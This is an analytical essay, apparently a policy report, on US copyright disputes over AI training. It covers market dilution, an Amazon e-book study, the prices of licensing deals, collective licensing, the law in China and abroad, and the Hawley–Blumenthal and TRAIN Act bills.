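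The authors suing OpenAI also object to summaries and to outlines for sequels. OpenAI replied that nobody who wanted to read *The Corrections*, Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel, would settle for a short summary, and that Wikipedia offers summaries free. That is convincing for a novel but would be much less so for a news report, whose readers may want only the facts. Copyright doesn't protect facts, however.

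The developer is a lost customer too, since it took a $5 book without paying. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs argue in their brief that this kind of piracy harms the market. OpenAI says that it could have used a library or a bookseller, and that one lost sale is too small to matter. Chhabria agreed that isolated lost sales to developers could not outweigh such a transformative purpose, while Alsup counted Anthropic's failure to buy the books against it. If fifty developers each took a copy, the novelist would lose $250, which is trivial for her. For a developer that took millions of books, the total price would not be trivial.

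### Why lost licence fees are called circular

The novelist might say that the developer should have paid her for permission to train. The developer needed permission only if the copying was unfair, and a court considers the harm the copying did when deciding whether it was fair. If the court counts the unpaid fee as that harm, it assumes she was owed a fee before deciding whether she was.

The Second Circuit has dealt with the problem in two decisions that bind Judge Stein. In *Texaco*, the photocopying case, it counted lost fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to be developed. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The judges held that a copyright owner cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use, and cannot block such a use by starting to sell licences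 for it.

Together, the decisions make the first factor determine whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Texaco's photocopies had no new purpose, so the lost fees counted. If Stein finds training transformative, *Bill Graham* probably defeats the novelist's claim, however many developers are buying licences. If he finds that it isn't, the fees count under *Texaco*, but OpenAI would already be in serious trouble. *Texaco* therefore helps the publishers less than it first appears to. The Copyright Alliance told Stein that "robust licensing markets" for training exist, which helps to satisfy *Texaco* but does little to get around *Bill Graham*.

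Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found training transformative and refused to count lost licence fees as market harm. Chhabria did not need to decide whether a market for licences existed, because he thought the authors had no right to monopolise it. None of the thirteen authors suing Meta had ever licensed a book for training or received an offer. OpenAI made a similar argument in New York, citing a judge there who had found no licensing market for lawyers' court filings because negotiating licences would have cost too much.

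Chhabria nonetheless expected developers to end up paying for books. If dilution means that training is not fair use, a developer needs permission, and the novelist can charge for it. In his view, the novelist can charge that fee only because the developer loses on fair use, so the missing fee can't be a reason for the developer to lose.

### Market dilution, premise by premise

Chhabria's argument for dilution can be set out in five steps:

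1. Training on copyrighted novels makes a model better at writing novels.
2. People use the model to produce large numbers of novels quickly and cheaply.
3. Some readers buy those novels in place of the ones it trained on, or never come across the originals.
4. The lost sales count as harm under section 107, even if the new novels copy no protected wording.
5. The harm is large enough to outweigh the transformative purpose of training.

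To judge market harm, Chhabria asked how the novelist would fare if developers had trained language models without copyrighted books, not if the models had never existed. If a model trained only on Jane Austen and other authors long out of copyright could write romances that sold just as well, copying her novel did her no harm. He doubted that it could, because the evidence showed that training on books makes models more creative and better at long texts.

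Her own novel is still a tiny part of the training data, and leaving it out would have made no noticeable difference. Sag calls individual rights "a poor fit" for "speculative collective harms" of this sort. The usual reply is that *Campbell* requires courts to consider widespread copying. All the other copied novels then count too, but it also means that she is complaining about an effect her own book hardly contributed to.

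Most of the legal argument is about whether such lost sales count as harm at all. OpenAI and the Justice Department say they don't, because copyright protects expression and nobody owns a genre such as romance. Their best authority in New York is the Google Books decision. The judges in that case accepted that a snippet might give a reader the one historical fact she needed and so lose the author a sale, but they refused to count the loss because the author didn't own the fact. OpenAI says the same must be true of a sale lost to a book that shares only a genre.

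Chhabria replies that Congress told courts to consider "the effect of the use upon the potential market" for the work. The use is the developer's copying of the whole novel, and nothing in those words requires the harm to come through a similar book. When a reader buys a machine-written romance instead of a novelist's, he wrote, "indirect substitution is still substitution". Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright professor Jane Ginsburg, add that any liability would come from the initial copying, so someone who publishes a competing romance without copying anything does nothing wrong.

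Meta objected that no earlier case had been decided on dilution, and Chhabria accepted this. He explained that earlier courts were comparing one new work with one old one, so the indirect effect was too small to matter, whereas a model can produce millions of works. OpenAI has since argued, in the New York case, that a kind of loss the law ignores doesn't count just because it is larger. The Supreme Court has said that a savage review can destroy a book's sales without causing harm in the copyright sense. But a review doesn't give people another romance to read instead of the book, as a model can.

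Chhabria and OpenAI disagree about whether even a single competing novel does harm of the relevant kind. OpenAI thinks it does none, in which case a million would make no difference. Chhabria thinks it does a little, which courts can usually disregard, but if he is right, the harm from a million novels might decide the case.

The most widely shared objection is that counting dilution as market harm would also restrict lawful competitors. The game companies in the reverse engineering cases copied code to sell rival products, and the judges called their competition legitimate. OpenAI says dilution would turn copyright into "a law that prohibits competition from new expression", and Kang has explained the Authors Alliance's fear that the rule would spread beyond AI. Chhabria distinguished the game companies because their products, unlike a language model, did not benefit from the creative expression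 in what they copied. An ordinary writer who learned from other people's novels also has some protection, because a plaintiff must show a substantial effect on the market, though it would be up to judges to keep that threshold high.

OpenAI quotes a treatise by William Patry, whose work Chhabria relied on for the burden of proof, as calling the theory "nuts". That is too harsh, because the theory fits the words of the statute quite naturally. But Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, which has refused to count sales lost to unprotected facts. That is a serious obstacle to counting sales lost to an unprotected genre.

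### Machine-written novels on Amazon

The Authors Guild reported in September that the authors' brief in New York described "a torrent of AI-generated books of all types". In October they gave up the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which had been their most detailed support for that claim.

The researchers took a random sample of 14,419 e-books, almost all self-published genre fiction, published between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out books with practically no sales. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and matched the results to daily Amazon sales. They counted a book as having "substantial" AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of it. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

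| | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to a quarter AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover each book's launch, including any advance orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale. AI-heavy books sold worse than the rest, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. One earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales. Of the 385 authors who kept publishing such books, 287 released more each month than before. People are therefore using models to write novels in quantity, and readers are buying them, though many of the books are partly human work. Raising the cut-off for AI-heavy books from a quarter of the text to half reduces their share of revenue to 7.1 percent.

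The headline finding, that average revenue per book fell, is less impressive because this would probably have happened even without AI. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But books usually sell best when they are new, and the sample contains nothing published before 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter and most were old by the last.

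A better measure is launch revenue per book, which fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genre groups, counting only books with no AI text. This suggests that human writers were doing worse, and that weak AI books weren't simply lowering the average. Revenue per human-written book rose by 35 percent in the remaining group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI spread latest and least. The researchers take this as a sign that a market-wide slump didn't cause the declines elsewhere. It is suggestive, but one genre group could differ for many reasons, and launch revenue had risen in 2024 while AI books were already spreading. The researchers describe their findings as associations, not proof of cause.

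They also looked for rare phrases that appear in no more than five books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Among the 200 top-earning books in each group, such phrases covered 41.6 percent of the AI-heavy books and 37.2 percent of those with no AI text. For prize-winning novels the figure was 19.1 percent. The gap between the two groups of bestsellers is small, and the researchers say the measure cannot show copying from any particular book. Dilution would look more like ordinary copying if AI books sold well because they reused other writers' distinctive language.

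Chhabria's questions show how much the study leaves open.

| What Chhabria wanted to know | What the study offers |
|---|---|
| Can the defendant's model write such books? | Shows that some models can, without identifying OpenAI's |
| Do they compete with the plaintiffs' books? | Covers self-published genre fiction, a different market from most of the named plaintiffs' |
| How many sales do they take? | About a fifth of sales in the sample by mid-2026, some of which might not have gone to other books |
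| How would the threat compare if developers could not copy the books? | Nothing |

Section 107 concerns the market for the copied work, but every novel in the study came out in 2023 or later, so none of them can have been among the pirated books that OpenAI used for GPT-3.5, which was already on the market in 2022. Our novelist's older romance might well have suffered in the same way as the new ones, but the researchers did not measure that.

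### Who paid for the study?

Nobody has established who paid for the paper. OpenAI and Microsoft told Stein that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it, which the plaintiffs and the researchers denied in sworn statements. On 2 October the plaintiffs gave notice that they would stop relying on the paper. On 6 October Stein barred them from citing it and struck out a supplementary report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). The plaintiffs had not opposed the motion, and Stein's one-paragraph order did not settle who funded the paper.

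Chakrabarty was one of the authors' own expert witnesses, and one of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data, so there was reason for caution about the research whoever paid for it. Stein did not find anything wrong with the research, however. His order applies only to the authors' class cases and does not affect their other evidence of market harm. But it does leave them closer to the position of the authors who lost to Meta, since OpenAI says they have no empirical analysis of their own. They can still cite *Hachette*, which binds Stein, for the idea that a court may infer harm without figures, though that case involved free copies of the same books the publishers were selling.

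### Famous novelists, readers and newspapers

OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, found no fall in the plaintiffs' sales that he could attribute to ChatGPT. This is compatible with the Amazon study, because his figures are mostly for established writers. Chhabria had predicted that readers who want a book by a particular famous author would go on buying it, while AI might keep "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed.

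His comparison with books that OpenAI had not trained on also could not have detected dilution. A machine-written romance competes with all human-written romances, including those the model was not trained on. If large numbers of machine-written books hurt sales in both groups equally, the comparison would show no difference. His finding that the plaintiffs' sales did not systematically fall after ChatGPT's launch is better evidence about dilution, at least for famous authors.

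Research on what readers like is mixed. Three of the Amazon researchers reported in 2025 that readers preferred the output of AI trained on copyrighted books to work by expert human writers, which supports the idea that the training matters. But liking a piece of writing in an experiment is very different from buying a novel. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel found that new book releases had nearly tripled since 2022. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books whose previews looked machine-written got lower ratings and sold less.

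Chhabria thought news was more vulnerable to market harm than fiction, because news readers mostly want clear and accurate information and care less about who wrote it. This also weakens the newspapers' legal claim, since copyright doesn't protect information. The public can't easily check OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT doesn't change visits to news sites because, PPC Land reported, the parties blacked out traffic figures and revenue comparisons in the filings they released.

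Freelance writers may be losing commissions to chatbots as well, but that alone would not show the kind of harm section 107 describes. A copywriter who loses a client loses future work, while the articles she has already written, which a developer may have copied, might be worth as much as before.

### What would settle it

Market substitution is the best supported of the three kinds of harm in law, and a plaintiff who could show that a chatbot regularly reproduces her novel would have a strong case before any of these judges. The evidence so far is that chatbots almost never do this with novels. The romance novelist is more likely to lose money through dilution, but nobody has yet shown that copying books like hers caused such a loss, and the law may not count it. Her lost licence fee is unlikely to affect the outcome unless she has already won on transformative use.

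A fair test of dilution would need two models that differ only in whether their training data included copyrighted novels. Researchers could have both write romances, sell them without saying which model wrote which, and compare what readers bought. If the two sets sold equally well, the main factual premise of dilution would fail. Amazon's purchase records would show whether people who buy machine-written romances buy fewer human-written ones or just read more. The courts have neither the test results nor the purchase records. For substitution, the experts would need to search ordinary conversations for close paraphrases as well as exact matches. For news, the parties would have to publish the traffic figures they have blacked out.

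## Could developers pay, and would paying help China?

The government's policy also rests on two factual claims that have little to do with market harm. In July 2025, Trump said that paying for every work is impractical and that China isn't paying. Developers' contracts are the best evidence on whether they could pay.

### What developers already buy

Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, tracks AI content licensing deals. By June 2026 he had found 91 public ones, including 48 for news, 16 for music and other audio, and 12 for images or video, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). By September he had found 99.

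Prices are harder to find. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations firm's list of news and platform deals, gives a price for about one deal in five, and the parties have not confirmed most of the terms. In the table below, the book price comes from Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024), the Shutterstock figure from Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, and the rest from Everything-PR.

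| Seller and buyer | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | $250 million or more over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Training and use of current articles |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Training and use in Meta's chatbot |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training and use in Alexa and a shopping assistant |
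| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | A data feed for training and search |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years | Training |
| Shutterstock and several developers | More than $100 million in total | Training on images |

The Times's deal with Amazon covers training, as Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) confirms. This helps the newspaper show that people pay for training, not just access. But Amazon bought several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much it paid for training.

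The HarperCollins licence is better evidence because it mainly covers training. The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books* identifies the buyer as Microsoft, a defendant in the New York case. A judge who finds training transformative may still disregard the fee because of the circularity objection.

HarperCollins could not license its whole catalog. According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, trade publishers normally have to ask each author first because their standard contracts leave AI licensing rights with the author. Authors who agreed got half of the $5,000, a split the Guild thought far too generous to the publisher. Microsoft promised to limit word-for-word output and not to train on pirated copies.

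Academic publishers have sold more. Wiley earned $49 million from AI in its 2026 financial year, about 3 percent of its revenue, according to Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’*. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) reported that one $20 million Wiley deal included other publishers' content. The buyer could therefore deal with one seller instead of several. Hershberger's *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing* (2025) reported that Bloomsbury has invited its academic and professional authors to opt in to AI licensing for a 20 percent royalty.

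Music companies publish few prices. The Copyright Alliance told Judge Stein about record company deals with Stability AI, Nvidia and a start-up called Klay. Its list also includes a deal that lets the AI search company Perplexity show Getty Images' pictures in its answers, but this is weak evidence of a market for training licenses.

AI licensing deals are moving away from training. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that it is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50 percent. A developer can copy an old article once and keep it, but it needs a publisher's cooperation to get a reliable feed of new ones. Meta's recent contracts are for this kind of access. People Inc., a magazine company, called its Meta licence an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", and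 Condé Nast has also signed with Meta (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026).

### The price of half a million books

The Anthropic settlement covered 482,460 works. A judge approved it in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Judge Approves $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). At the HarperCollins price of $5,000 each, a three-year licence for that many books would cost roughly $2.4 billion, or about $800 million a year. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year.

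| Number of books | Cost for three years | Cost per year | Share of $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482,460 | $2.4 billion | $0.8 billion | 1% |
| 1 million | $5 billion | $1.7 billion | 2% |
| 7 million | $35 billion | $11.7 billion | 15% |

The last row roughly matches the number of files in Anthropic's pirated library, including duplicates. A company of Microsoft's size could clearly afford the amounts in the first two rows.

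Negotiating with rights holders would also cost money, though probably less than the fees themselves. If clearing the rights to each book took one person a full working day, clearing 482,460 books would take about 2,000 people one year. At $150,000 a person, that would cost about $300 million.

The price is the weakest part of the estimate. Microsoft and HarperCollins agreed on it for a limited set of books, at a time when Microsoft might have won the right to train for free. If courts required permission, famous novelists could charge far more, while owners of forgotten textbooks might accept much less because they would otherwise make no sale.

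A developer can also buy the book without buying permission to train on it. Authors suing Apple allege that the company scanned printed books for its models in a programme called Project Borders, according to Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026). They say Apple had calculated that this was cheaper than licensing e-books, according to The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training*. This is plausible, because if a second-hand copy and its scanning cost $20, half a million books would cost $10 million, a 250th of the licence fee. Judge Alsup approved this method in the Anthropic case. If the allegation is true, it suggests that Apple avoided licences because of their price, not because they were unavailable.

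Books are also a small part of the text used to train a language model. If each of the 482,460 books has 100,000 words, they total 48 billion words. OpenAI says its models need up to tens of trillions of words. The HarperCollins price works out to five cents a word. At that price, ten trillion words would cost $500 billion, which no developer could pay.

Google's payment of $60 million a year for Reddit's enormous archive suggests that most web text would sell for much less. But many owners of web text are impossible to find, so if developers needed permission, they would have to leave out works such as abandoned blogs and anonymous recipes. Trump was therefore right that developers could not make a deal for everything. He was wrong if he meant that they could not pay for books, newspapers, music catalogues and photo libraries, which are what most of the plaintiffs own.

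### One licence for many owners

Collective licensing would deal with part of the problem. Owners authorise a body to agree a price with the developer and divide the money among them by a formula. American songwriters have worked this way for more than a century. A radio station buys a blanket licence from ASCAP or BMI, the two largest such bodies, and can then play millions of songs without contacting the songwriters.

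In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to license content through a "Spotify-like" collective scheme for publishers, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). Payments depend on how much of a publisher's content the AI product uses and whether the product credits the publisher. Publishers may earn less for an article that the product uses only to check a fact.

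That formula works for retrieval, because a computer can record each article it fetches. Training leaves no such record, and nobody can say which documents produced a given answer. A body that licenses copyrighted material for training would probably have to pay by the work or by the word, which would reward publishers for quantity.

The legal obstacle in the United States is the antitrust ban on price-fixing, but it is not absolute. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the blanket licence for songs was not automatically illegal, partly because no songwriter could offer one alone. The licensing bodies ASCAP and BMI still operate under court decrees, and a judge can set the fee if they cannot agree on one with a buyer.

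A voluntary scheme that leaves each owner free to sell separately may therefore be lawful already. The News/Media Alliance has such a scheme with the AI company Bria, and any of the Alliance's roughly 2,200 publishers may join. The legal risk is greater if rival newspapers agree not to sell below a certain price. But a group that cannot threaten to withhold its members' articles has little power over a developer that can deal with each member separately.

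Publishers want that power because they face so few buyers. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, described the buyers to the Reuters Institute as "a handful of players with endless resources". Some publishers have started by working on common standards for AI licences through a coalition called SPUR, which the New York Times has joined (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

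The White House's proposed antitrust protection would let copyright owners bargain over price together, but it would do nothing for owners nobody can find. The Copyright Office's fallback, extended collective licensing, could cover them because it includes owners who never joined the licensing organization.

Somebody would still have to set up these licensing bodies. French book publishing had none for AI as of 3 December 2026, according to The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026). There does seem to be demand for them. *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* (Albanese, 2026) reports that more than half of the nearly 2,000 people surveyed by IFRRO, the international federation of licensing bodies, thought AI licences would greatly improve their finances. But IFRRO has a stake in the result because its members would run such schemes, and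 what people hope to earn is weak evidence of what developers would pay.

### Would fees protect the largest companies?

The Justice Department and Andreessen Horowitz both warned that requiring developers to pay would leave AI to a few rich companies. A start-up could not spend $800 million a year on books, and the existing deals also give the warning some support. OpenAI had signed 24 of the 91 deals that Kelly had found by June, nearly twice as many as Microsoft or Meta.

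But smaller AI companies have found ways to pay without much cash. Bria gives publishers half its revenue from the news scheme, divided according to how often its business customers use their articles. ProRata, which runs a search service called Gist, promises publishers half its revenue. Under such terms, a start-up with no customers owes almost nothing, but publishers may earn almost nothing too. Kelly said in September that, as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid them.

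Revenue sharing does not help developers who give their models away, since they may have no revenue to share, but they can train on material that is already free to use. In 2025 a group of researchers, including members of the non-profit EleutherAI, trained two small models entirely on openly licensed and public domain text. They reported that the models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size. This shows that a small team can build a working model from such text. However, those Llama models were already about two years old or more, and nobody has shown that the same approach could produce one of today's best models.

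The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) proposes that Congress fund the release of federal datasets to companies and universities in formats suitable for AI training. Small and open developers would gain the most from these datasets if they had to pay for other text.

Congress could protect small developers by basing fees on revenue and exempting start-ups and researchers. A judge who rejects a fair use defence can only decide what that defendant owes, so a court loss would be more dangerous for small developers than a well-designed statute would be.

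### What Chinese law says about training

Trump's claim about China concerns both its law and its companies' behavior. The law is unsettled, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit developers from infringing intellectual property rights when they train but do not specify whether training without permission is infringement. *China GenAI Litigation Update*, a review published in January 2026, found no representative court ruling on the question.

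China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, six days after the Justice Department filed its brief in New York. The guidance did not address unlicensed training. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, explained that opinions had differed widely, according to Meng (2026), in *Supreme People's Court Issues Important Opinions*.

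*Top Court Clarifies Rules for AI Intellectual Property Cases* (An, 2026) summarised the arguments on each side, as recorded by the officials who drafted the guidance. Supporters of free training said that it resembles human learning, seldom reproduces works and involves too many scattered owners to license one by one. Opponents said that models can reproduce or compete with the works, that commercial and non-commercial training should be treated differently, and that the permitted uses in China's copyright law do not cover training. American fair use is not limited to a fixed list of uses, so US law may be more favourable to developers on this last point.

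Chinese lawyers also disagree about whether training on copyrighted work without permission is fair use. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide to Chinese law, says training may be fair use if it is transformative, takes a reasonable amount and does not damage the market for the works. A leading Chinese scholar argues that most training in the country fails the legal test, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*.

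The best-known rulings concern pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, that AI services generated for their users. A court in Hangzhou held a platform liable for failing to prevent infringement by its users and awarded 30,000 yuan, about $4,000, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. A court in Guangzhou awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, against another platform but refused to order it to delete training data.

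Mondaq's *Copyright Infringement Risks and Judicial Practices* interprets that refusal as a sign that Chinese judges want to be lenient toward a young industry. The case is weak evidence of this. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), the platform had bought its image generator from another company, and the court did not rule on training.

The September guidance offers better evidence of leniency. It tells judges to require proof of fault in most AI cases, so that the industry does not bear too much liability at an early stage, according to the People's Daily (2026). But if an owner shows that a model produced something substantially similar to her work, a developer who denies infringement has to provide evidence about its training data and how it trained the model. The plaintiffs in New York have fought for such information for years.

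In practice, Chinese developers have little to fear from copyright suits at home. The largest award in the Ultraman cases was about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic would have faced for only 14 books at the maximum American rate. Trump was therefore roughly right about the pressure on Chinese companies, though Chinese law restricts them more than he implied. It is unclear how much they pay for training data, because there is no Chinese equivalent of Kelly's list.

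### Other countries and moving abroad

Other governments have chosen rules that do not fit Trump's picture of a contest between paying and not paying.

| Place | Commercial training without permission | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Allowed on works the developer can lawfully access | Owners may opt out |
| Japan | Allowed if the purpose is analysis and not enjoyment of the work | Must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests |
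| United Kingdom | No specific exception | The existing exception covers only non-commercial research |
| China | Unsettled | Developers must respect intellectual property rights |

Even the EU's exception is uncertain in scope. A German court applied an exception for text and data mining to a non-profit that had assembled a dataset, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). In November 2025 a court in Munich held that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. The British government proposed an opt-out system in 2024, but artists objected strongly, and by March 2026 it was no longer the government's preferred option.

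If American courts required payment, a developer could consider training in Japan, because US copyright law generally does not apply to copying done entirely abroad. Location also mattered in Getty Images' British suit against Stability AI, where Getty dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The judge then held, in November 2025, that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures.

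Moving training abroad would not remove all the legal risk. If a model has memorised protected passages, an American court might treat the weights as a copy when the company brings them into the United States. The model's answers to American users could also infringe copyright. The developer would also have to collect its data abroad and find enough chips and electricity there. Congress could set conditions for selling a model in the United States, wherever it was trained. The EU's AI Act attempts this by requiring companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs. A similar American rule would apply to Chinese companies selling models in the United States, but not to models they sell elsewhere.

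A developer that did leave would be more likely to go to Japan than to China. The United States would lose some data centres and jobs, which matters to an administration that wants both at home, but that is different from handing the technology to a rival.

### Copyright and the gap with China

The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Copyright can hardly explain that gap, since developers in both countries have mostly trained on copyrighted work without permission. Japan has had a copyright exception for AI training since 2019 and has not become a leader in language models, so permissive copyright law is not enough to make a country a leader.

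Access to chips is a more convincing cause of the gap between American and Chinese developers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, while American companies have been able to buy as many as their suppliers could make. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the chip ban was.

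Chinese developers may also have trained their models on answers from American ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Where this happens, anything that slowed the development of American models would slow some of their Chinese competitors too, though probably by less.

Paying for copyrighted work would end the United States' lead only if it made American models noticeably worse or delayed them considerably. The fees for books and news look too small to do that to the largest companies. Leaving out all work whose owner cannot be found might do more damage, especially if Chinese developers kept using it. The evidence in the Meta case suggested that books improve a model's writing. Even a modest loss of quality could matter because the US lead is only a matter of months, but no one has publicly measured how much a leading model would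 lose without unlicensed text.

A large award for past copying threatens developers more than future fees would. The maximum statutory damages for a million works are nearly twice what Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in a year. Congress could limit those penalties and still require developers to pay from then on. The administration's warning about China is a reasonable argument for limiting the penalties, but a much weaker one for exempting developers from payment altogether.

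## The contest in Congress

Congress could cap the damages, set a price for training or exempt it altogether, none of which a judge can do in a lawsuit. It has three broad choices: declare training lawful, require developers to get consent or pay, or only make them disclose what they used. In March 2026 the White House asked lawmakers not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision on fair use. That request seems to rule out the first two choices while the cases continue. It is less clear whether it rules out a disclosure requirement, which would leave everyone's rights unchanged but let copyright owners find out whom to sue.

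Lawmakers have enacted none of the three. According to Giella, the Congressional Research Service, which advises members, concluded in November that existing copyright doctrine still governs AI and no AI-specific statute does. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The hearing on pirated books

On 16 July 2025, a week before Trump's speech on AI, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on how AI companies had obtained books. *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, lists five witnesses, none from an AI company: Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta; Michael Smith, who studies piracy at Carnegie Mellon University; the law professors Bhamati Viswanathan and Edward Lee; and the thriller writer David Baldacci.

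Pritt testified that Meta had downloaded well over 200 terabytes of pirated books and articles and had sent more than 40 terabytes to other people. He said the downloads included at least 12 books by members of the subcommittee, along with Trump's *The Art of the Deal*. Pritt was an advocate for one side, but his testimony about sharing matters because the judge in the Meta case had left the authors' distribution claim undecided three weeks earlier.

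Hawley went further than his witness, calling Meta's behaviour criminal and saying AI companies had taken every book and article ever written. That last claim is an exaggeration. Whether Meta's behaviour was criminal is doubtful, because criminal infringement has to be wilful and a federal judge had just accepted that Meta's purpose in downloading the books was highly transformative. The Copyright Alliance preferred the senators' view. In *The Largest IP Theft in History*, it contrasted the senators with courts that "may struggle to articulate" what is disturbing about the downloads.

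Michael Smith presented the most evidence. He and his colleagues had reviewed more than 40 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that piracy reduces creators' earnings and discourages investment in new work, and that enforcement reduces piracy. But ordinary piracy involves people who take films and songs to enjoy them, often instead of buying them. A developer that takes one copy of a novel costs the novelist one sale. Smith also argued that if developers may train on pirated copies, people have a reason to add new works to pirate libraries. This argument applies better to AI. Pritt quoted one such library, Anna's Archive, which says on its website that these libraries were dying until AI came along.

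According to Giella, Baldacci said that when he found an AI system could produce storylines like his, he felt as if someone had stolen everything he had ever created. Copyright doesn't protect general plots, so his complaint is closer to market dilution than to copying. Lee, whose work the Justice Department later cited, told the senators that fair use and licensing could coexist.

The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Richard Durbin of Illinois, offered a lesson in intellectual property from a restaurant he once owned. A man telephoned to say that the band had played ten songs licensed by BMI and six by ASCAP, and Durbin, after some resistance, began paying a monthly fee. The story is a good argument for collective licensing, but OpenAI can make a much more substantial fair use argument than a restaurant that plays songs to its customers.

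Publishers Weekly's *Senate Hearing Debates AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025) described the hearing as giving publishers and authors some hope. Hawley made a conditional commitment, saying "we need to change the law" if it does nothing for an author whose books a giant company has taken, according to IPWatchdog's *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft* (2025).

### A right to refuse

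Five days later, Senator Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2367. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), published by his office, Hawley said AI companies had left creators with "zero recourse". That was too strong, at least for authors with registered books, since Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement the following month.

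The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), in the text AGORA carries, would let people sue anyone who used their "covered data" without express prior consent. Covered data includes personal information and any copyright-protected work created by an individual. Training a commercial generative model on such data counts as a use. Successful plaintiffs would receive the largest of their actual losses, three times the defendant's profits from the use, or $1,000, and could also seek punitive damages and an injunction. Unlike the owners in the Anthropic settlement, they would not need to have registered their work.

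The bill does not mention fair use and does not need to, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and Hawley and Blumenthal would create a separate wrong, with consent as the defence. OpenAI could win on fair use before Judge Stein and still owe money to every writer who had not agreed. The National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) concluded that the bill would make the fair use defence effectively meaningless, which seems right.

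Under the sponsors' bill, a company could not rely on consent buried in its terms of service to share data with a third party. It also could not rely on consent it required for using a product if it used the data for more than the product reasonably needed. Users' earlier agreements to arbitrate or to stay out of class actions would not be enforceable.

The drafting has odd results, however. The right to sue belongs to the individual, so a New York Times reporter might have a claim over an article whose copyright belongs to the newspaper, and a company that bought a licence to the newspaper's archive might also need each reporter's consent. The bill also extends far beyond AI, since it covers any information that relates to a specific person, and training is only one example of a forbidden use. Read literally, it would require a newspaper to get a councillor's consent to report how she voted.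 Courts would surely not allow that under the First Amendment, but the senators would have to rewrite the definition before their colleagues could sensibly vote for the bill.

### Finding out what a developer used

The TRAIN Act is more modest. Senator Peter Welch's office (2025) explained in *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* that copyright owners have no reliable way to confirm whether an AI company trained on their work, and that current law does not require the company to tell them. Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2025 with Democrat Adam Schiff of California and Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Hawley. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House version in January 2026.

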